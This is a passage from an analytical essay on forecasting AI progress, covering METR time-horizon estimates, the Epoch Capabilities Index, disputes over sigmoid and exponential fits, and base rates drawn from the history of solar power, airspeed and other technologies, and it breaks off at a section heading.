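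Three benchmarks built to be very hard show how fast this can now happen. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test from Epoch AI. The best score at launch was about 5%, and according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months later. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of them while leading models scored below 1%. The later score is from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. Its early result is from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) and its later one is from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

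| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, revised version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 22 months |

Converting the scores to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), removes the flattening near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose about 5.7 units a year and the record on Humanity's Last Exam about 1.9. The same companies' models set both records over much the same period, so the threefold difference in speed must come largely from the tests. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath problems and the later score on Humanity's Last Exam allowed tools.

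Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Whether the benchmark counts as saturated depends on which setup one accepts.

### Putting different tests on one scale

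The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, by choosing the values that best fit the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

An invented example shows why this gives a longer record. An older test has a difficulty of 130 and a newer one 160, both with a steepness of 0.1, and each model is 20 points better than the last.

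| Ability | Score on older test | Score on newer test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |
| 190 | 99.8% | 95% |

The index rises by 20 each time, while scores on the older test rise by 38, 10 and then under 2 percentage points. Someone who followed only that test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The index can show the steady rise only because some models were tested on both the old test and the new one. If every model scored 100% on the old test and 0% on the new one, nobody could tell how much harder the new one was.

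A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that giving up an interpretable unit is what allows the ECI to combine so many benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability is an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI doesn't show that ability is growing at a constant rate.

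### How METR measures time horizons

METR chose a unit that people can interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR now estimates in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of its 228 tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead.
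2. The AI system attempts every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each system, METR fits a curve in which the log odds of success are α − β log₂ *t*, where *t* is the human time. The odds are even at *t* = 2^(α/β), which is the 50% horizon.
4. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. Its slope gives the doubling time.

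The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A system's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times had no prior knowledge of the projects, so the fair comparison for an AI system is with a new hire or a freelancer.

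METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they add less information than they appear to. A curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately, and METR (2026) acknowledges that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Those results flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks.

### The doubling time and the latest figures

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates have been shorter.

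*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its task set in January 2026, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months based on the revised data. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and spending on it could no longer grow faster than the rest.

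That slowdown had not appeared by late November 2026. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models up to GPT-6 Astra. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

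Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become much less certain as the horizons have grown. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025) cites these figures as a reason for caution. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few long tasks, and the times humans need to complete them were guesses more often than for shorter tasks. When a model solves nearly all the other tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few results.

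Small choices in the analysis then matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in regularisation, a penalty that stops fitted values from becoming extreme. METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The November update added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on two of the open-ended tasks. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily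 use reinforcement learning.

### The sigmoid dispute

A time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it doesn't have to follow an S-curve as a benchmark score does, but it still might. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026, later at the ICML conference), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth even in the short term. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

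The sigmoid fitted those 15 points far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are hard to compare, because they chose the sigmoid to minimise that error, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, long horizons carry much more weight. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 256, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 100% gives only 16. The sigmoid's shape therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models, and very little on the six years of earlier growth. The sigmoid also had three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data used to fit it.

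A sigmoid and an exponential start out almost identical, so better statistics would not have settled the question. When a sigmoid with ceiling *K* has reached height *h*, the exponential it first followed is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*/*K*). The gap is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling and reaches a factor of two at the inflection point, halfway up. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from the estimate divided by about 2.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 4.2. Combining several models narrows the uncertainty, but a sigmoid could still get most of the way to its midpoint before anyone could distinguish it from an exponential. With an initial doubling time of four months, going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about 13 months.

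METR had given a similar reason for not fitting sigmoids. With only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Moss showed that the problem is general by fitting four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Since the data don't show when the trend will end, some forecasters use only its age and assume it will last about as long again.

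Results from later models have tested the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5's result of 2 hours 17 minutes, the curve's ceiling was below about four and a half hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
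| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR had published the Opus 4.5 result in December 2025, before the paper appeared, but the model was not among the paper's 15. Its interval was too wide to show whether it was above the ceiling. The Opus 4.6 result was clearly above it, since even the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. A 40-hour working week is about nine times the ceiling.

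The original seven-month exponential also underestimated growth. Extended from GPT-5, it gives just over four hours for February 2026, again below the whole interval for Opus 4.6.

A second model from Ge and colleagues has held up somewhat better. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning, and the projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. After that, growth would slow unless a new breakthrough arrived. METR's November results show no slowdown, but a defender could answer that a breakthrough did arrive, perhaps the one behind the sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured. Because that reply is available, the model is hard to refute and not much use for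 forecasting.

The paper's mathematical proof also doesn't account for the speed-up in METR's record. It shows that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points can look like sustained exponential growth before it flattens. In that simplified version, every component is already growing at the start, and the growth rate of the product is the sum of terms 1 − σ(*x* − *i*α), where *x* is time and *i*α is the inflection point of component *i*. Each term shrinks over time, so growth can only slow. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because it switches reasoning on partway through, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

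Ge and colleagues gave the wrong date for the turning point, but their more modest claim still stands, that a good exponential fit is weak evidence about how long growth will continue. The idea that a smooth curve may consist of several advances, each of which runs out, is also still plausible.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, the coding test with limited attempts. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to curves that reach infinity on a fixed date, and scored each on how well it predicted the following six months. Epoch then added the next observation and repeated the test. This is a hindcast, so a curve can't score well merely by matching the points it was fitted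 to.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described progress on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the hindcast supports a speed-up but doesn't give a precise growth rate. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they began letting models write more before answering.

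A single line fitted WeirdML best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's results on judgement tasks add to this concern.

Lewis's objection about scales also partly applies here. Replotting an index on a different scale can turn a gentle upward bend into a straight line. It can't remove a sharp corner, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the corner by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A sudden doubling of the slope is therefore better evidence of a real change than a gradual curve. But new leading models arrive only every month or two, so it is often hard to tell a corner from a bend.

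A second speed-up may have followed at Anthropic, which METR examined between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

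METR thought AI assistance might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public data also allow other readings. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and suggests that the larger Mythos models brought a one-off jump, after which the slope was 1.63 times the earlier one.

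nostalgebraist disputes that there was a second speed-up of the whole field. If reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the leading edge should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Each company's own record instead contains one doubling, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI set the pace after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up after its own. On this view, Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

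The timing fits METR's baseline, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. For much of that period OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic had not, and METR names Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth as a possible reason its estimate is too high. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the gains of late 2025. It found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but this is only moderate evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total.

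If a late start on reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's speed-up, its slope in 2027 should be roughly constant at a new level. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's index scores should start rising faster a second time. For now, the 2024 speed-up is well supported for mathematics and programming. Anthropic's speed-up is probably real too, but it is weak evidence that AI has begun to accelerate the field as a whole.

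### How far the time-horizon trend survives re-analysis

Two re-analyses from late 2026 tested METR's method on METR's own data. Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could only rise or stay flat, and fitted it to data from 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed for tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

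Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 of their scores. It mainly changed the horizons of systems from GPT-4's era, which were 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest systems. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

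In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) questioned METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats each figure as exact, although many rest on a few successful attempts or on a guess.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
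| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line down without changing its slope.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler identifies one that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If they were twice as fast as typical professionals on 16-hour tasks but no faster on 15-minute ones, METR would count six doublings between those lengths instead of the seven it would count using typical professionals' times. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of about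 3.1.

Errors in the level of the horizon matter less for forecasts several years ahead than errors in the doubling time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, being wrong about the level by a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months, and a tenfold error changes it by a year. Using a seven-month doubling time instead would change the forecast by much more. The claim that horizons on METR's tasks have been doubling every three to five months is fairly secure, but a claim that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon deserves little trust.

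It is less clear whether the doubling time applies to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. A critic of the chart replied in the AI publication Transformer that those results share the same weaknesses, including guessed task times, unrealistic tasks and heavy training by developers on that kind of problem. If so, the agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between independent measures would be. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may stop following human time on tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of their data. They cite two studies, on video understanding and on a broad range of economic tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

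The strongest challenge uses the companies' internal data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the ECI estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

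Part of that gap may come from the comparison. The longer horizons are converted from an index, and 80% horizons are less reliable. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Some real tasks may also be impossible for any model, for example because necessary information is missing. If 15% were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its 80% horizon much shorter.

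But a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without changing how fast it doubles. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short record, and employees may have given AI harder tasks as the models improved. If the slower growth continues on a fixed set of real tasks, though, METR's doubling time is specific to the kind of task METR uses.

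## The record of other technologies

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and the current growth in training compute only to about 2010. Neither record is long enough to show how such trends usually end. Transistors, solar panels, ships and aircraft have longer records, which researchers have used to work out how far ahead a trend can be extrapolated, how often progress jumps, and whether a trend's age helps predict how much longer it will last.

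### Extrapolating falling costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polyester fibre. They describe each cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if solar panels are unusually cheap one year, the forecast continues downward from the new price instead of returning to the old line. The estimate of μ is the total change in *y* over the past *m* years divided by *m*.

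Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift is never exactly right, which matters more the further ahead one looks. If *K* is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks), the expected squared error τ years ahead is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ comes from the new shocks. The τ²/*m* comes from the drift: averaging over *m* years leaves a variance of *K*²/*m* in the estimate, and extending it over τ years multiplies that by τ². Forecasters also have to estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). For a forecast five years ahead, this gives:

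| | 7 years of past changes | 20 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks (τ) | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the drift (τ²/*m*) | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| Sum | 8.57 | 6.25 |
| Correction for estimating *K* | × 1.5 | × 1.12 |
| Expected squared error, in units of *K*² | 12.9 | 7.0 |

Thirteen more years of data cut the expected squared error by almost half. Solar panel prices had a volatility of about 0.15, so a typical five-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 with the shorter record and 1.5 with the longer one.

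Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with a hindcast. For each past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to have the same sign, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. The match is less impressive because they set the parameter for this effect to 0.63 to fit the errors, while direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25.

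Forecasts improved as the window of past data lengthened, up to 16 years, the longest window that many of the records allowed. If rates of improvement had changed often, old data would have been misleading and short windows would have done better. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this well.

This is good evidence that falling costs tend to keep falling, but the choice of technologies favours that result. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the hindcast understates the risk that a technology will stop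 improving.

### Time or production

In this literature, "Moore's law" means a cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, means the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, that percentage is 23%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 of the same technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

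Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers gave it the true figures for future production. Production usually grows exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because adding up many years evens out the fluctuations. This makes the two laws almost the same. If log cost changes by ω for each unit of log cumulative production, and log cumulative production rises by *r* a year, then log cost changes by ω*r* a year. For solar panels, ω*r* is −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, which matches the measured yearly change, a fall in cost of about 11%.

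The forecasts differ once production growth changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, Moore's law would still predict a 70% fall in prices over ten years, while Wright's law would predict a 45% fall. Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation doesn't show that production drives costs down. Lower prices also raise demand, which may explain part of the correlation.

Machine learning has the same ambiguity. As long as compute grows steadily, even a long record can't show whether to forecast loss from the date or from compute.

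### How often progress jumps

In the random walk model, shocks are roughly similar in size, but some technologies have advanced in very large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 trends and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year, and the next record, five years later, is 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

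Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Many of these trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. AI Impacts therefore also counted "robust" jumps, which clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Ten events caused robust jumps of at least a hundred years in 12 of the trends (32%).

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

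- the Pyramid of Djoser, the first colossal stone building in Egypt;
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
- intercontinental ballistic missiles;
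- a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound on the rate for technological trends in general. The results also depend on the curve used for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a vertical line.

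Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but couldn't cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range grew, and the first non-stop crossing by air, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner's. Someone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, though it would have surprised anyone who followed only the record for Atlantic crossings. Grace makes the same point about missiles. This supports watching methods that still perform worse than the standard one but are improving faster, which is also the purpose of a scaling experiment.

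Changes in the rate of progress were about as common as large jumps. Grace finds at least one sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace tentatively concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely.

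Electronic components seem to show the opposite. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track the leading edge of 29 capabilities, such as memory speed. They defined an advance as a gain of more than about 26% from one observed year to the next. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 lasted a single year, and on average 79% of the three-year gain came in the first year. That share would be well above one third even if each year's gain were independent of the others, because each three-year window starts with a year chosen for its large gain. The advances are also tiny by AI Impacts' standards, so Grace could still be right about bigger ones.

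M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. Their basic model used only the history of each capability's leading edge. Adding 20 indicators, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the mix of products, made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Even plausible extra indicators need their own test on later data.

### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a base rate that didn't depend on how AI Impacts had selected its cases, so Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. Sempere classed 12 of the discontinuities as "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies, and guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large, robust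 jumps, or 4 in 50 (8%).

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the guess could be checked because the two lists overlapped. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. That share would raise the estimate from 8% to about 10%. But with only seven cases, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 10% to 82%, so the base rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

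The researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's entries were whole fields, such as robotics. A field contains many trends, so a jump is more likely somewhere in a field than in a single trend. Sempere re-sorted the list and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, which counts against this explanation, though broad fields had more medium-sized jumps.

The two base rates are compatible because AI Impacts' 32% describes promising candidates for a jump, while Sempere's 8% describes technologies in general. A figure near Sempere's is the better starting point for a trend that nobody has singled out as likely to jump. That figure covers a technology's whole history, so the chance in any one year is far smaller. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend's record, although very long ancient records lower that average.

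### Lindy's law

A cruder approach, Lindy's law, considers only a trend's age and predicts that it will last about as long again. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends this as the default for anyone who can't explain what drives a trend. On this view, people who predict that AI progress will soon level off should either present a model of its causes or accept the default.

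Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the last hour of so long a wait. If the sign said ten minutes, an eruption within the hour would be quite likely. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Let *T* be the trend's total life and *t* its age now. If there is nothing special about the present, *t*/*T* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
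2. The trend lasts at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which is the same as saying that *t*/*T* is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*).
3. A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 is at most *x* with probability *x*. The probability of lasting *s* more years is therefore *t*/(*t* + *s*).

Alexander dates the era of scaling in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a start date. Other reasonable choices change the answer much more:

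| Trend and start date | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute, from 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 62% |
| Improving language models, from 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| The scaling era, from 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| Faster growth in METR's time horizons, from 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

The older trends are also more loosely defined. "AI keeps improving" can remain true through many changes that would end "time horizons double every 3.5 months", so a forecaster can make a trend last longer by describing it more vaguely. When Alexander applies the rule, he counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, so the 22% includes the chance of a speed-up as well as a slowdown.

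The word "average" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the median or the mean. The formula makes the median remaining life equal to the present age, but the mean infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) states the law in terms of life expectancy, which is a mean. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the probability of lasting *s* more years becomes (*t*/(*t* + *s*))². The seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly double Alexander's figure.

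### What the rule assumes

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993. In 1969, he had applied the reasoning to the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that it would last roughly another 3 to 24 years, between a third of its age and three times its age. It fell 20 years later. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, nevertheless argues that the derivation is flawed.

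The first step is true of something picked at random whose age is unknown. After learning the age, a forecaster needs to know how long such things usually last. If *S*(*T*) is the share that survive beyond age *T*, the chance that something of age *t* lasts *s* more years is *S*(*t* + *s*)/*S*(*t*). This equals *t*/(*t* + *s*) only if *S* is proportional to 1/*T*, so that half of those that reach any age reach twice that age. The rule therefore assumes no typical lifespan.

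Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of them that it would die before reaching twice its age. Gott's formula makes that an even chance, and Caves offered two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Caves's paper *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) objects more broadly that the formula discards whatever people know about causes.

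Caves still considers the rule the best available when a forecaster can identify no relevant time scale, and Alexander also prefers a causal model where one exists, so their disagreement is small. Forecasters do have time scales for training compute, set by how long training runs can last and how much companies can spend on them, so Lindy's law is a poor guide to that trend. It is more defensible for predicting how long researchers will keep finding better methods, because nobody has a convincing model of that.

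### Solar power and airspeed

Forecasters can err by predicting a slowdown too early or by failing to predict one that happens. Alexander's main example of the first error, apart from the sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons, is the International Energy Agency's record on solar power. Year after year, the agency forecast that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

Extending the trend didn't work well either. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that simple extrapolation put solar at 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the agency put it at only 16% of electricity by 2050. The world had just over 3 terawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025 (Casey 2026, *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*), enough for roughly a tenth of its electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. The extrapolation will almost certainly prove far too high, but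 the agency's scenario looks far too low, since solar could reach 16% of electricity by about 2030 even at the reduced pace of 2026.

The slowdown has now begun. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the agency expects solar installations to fall from 634 gigawatts in 2025 to 547 in 2026, the first fall in over a decade. By another firm's count, reported in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), the last fall was in 2018. The main cause is a policy change in China, where solar producers now have to sell their power on the open market at much lower prices.

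This time, at least one forecaster, BloombergNEF, was too optimistic. *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that the firm predicted in December 2025 that installations would dip, but China slowed more than it expected. The firm cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 gigawatts in August to 584 in October and 556 at the end of November. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the last cut was the third of the year and puts the fall in Chinese installations at 37%. Total capacity will still grow by nearly a fifth in 2026, so whether the solar trend has broken depends on whether one measures yearly installations or the total. Nor does the slowdown show that the old forecasts had foresight, because a slowdown predicted every year will eventually happen.

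Airspeed is an example of the opposite error. The record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year from 1903 to 1956, and by 129 a year from then until 1976, when it reached about 2,200 miles an hour. It has not risen since. If the later rate had continued, the record would now be around 8,600.

Turbojets replaced propellers, and ramjets replaced turbojets, as each earlier technology reached its limit. In Alexander's account, the sequence stopped because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster than ramjets. A good engineer could have calculated the limit of ramjets, and a good economist could have seen that no country had reason to pay for the next step. Lindy's law would not have revealed either fact. Applied in 1976, it would have given a 59% chance that the airspeed record would keep rising for another 50 years if the trend is dated from 1903, or 29% if it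 is dated from 1956.

### How far this carries over to machine learning

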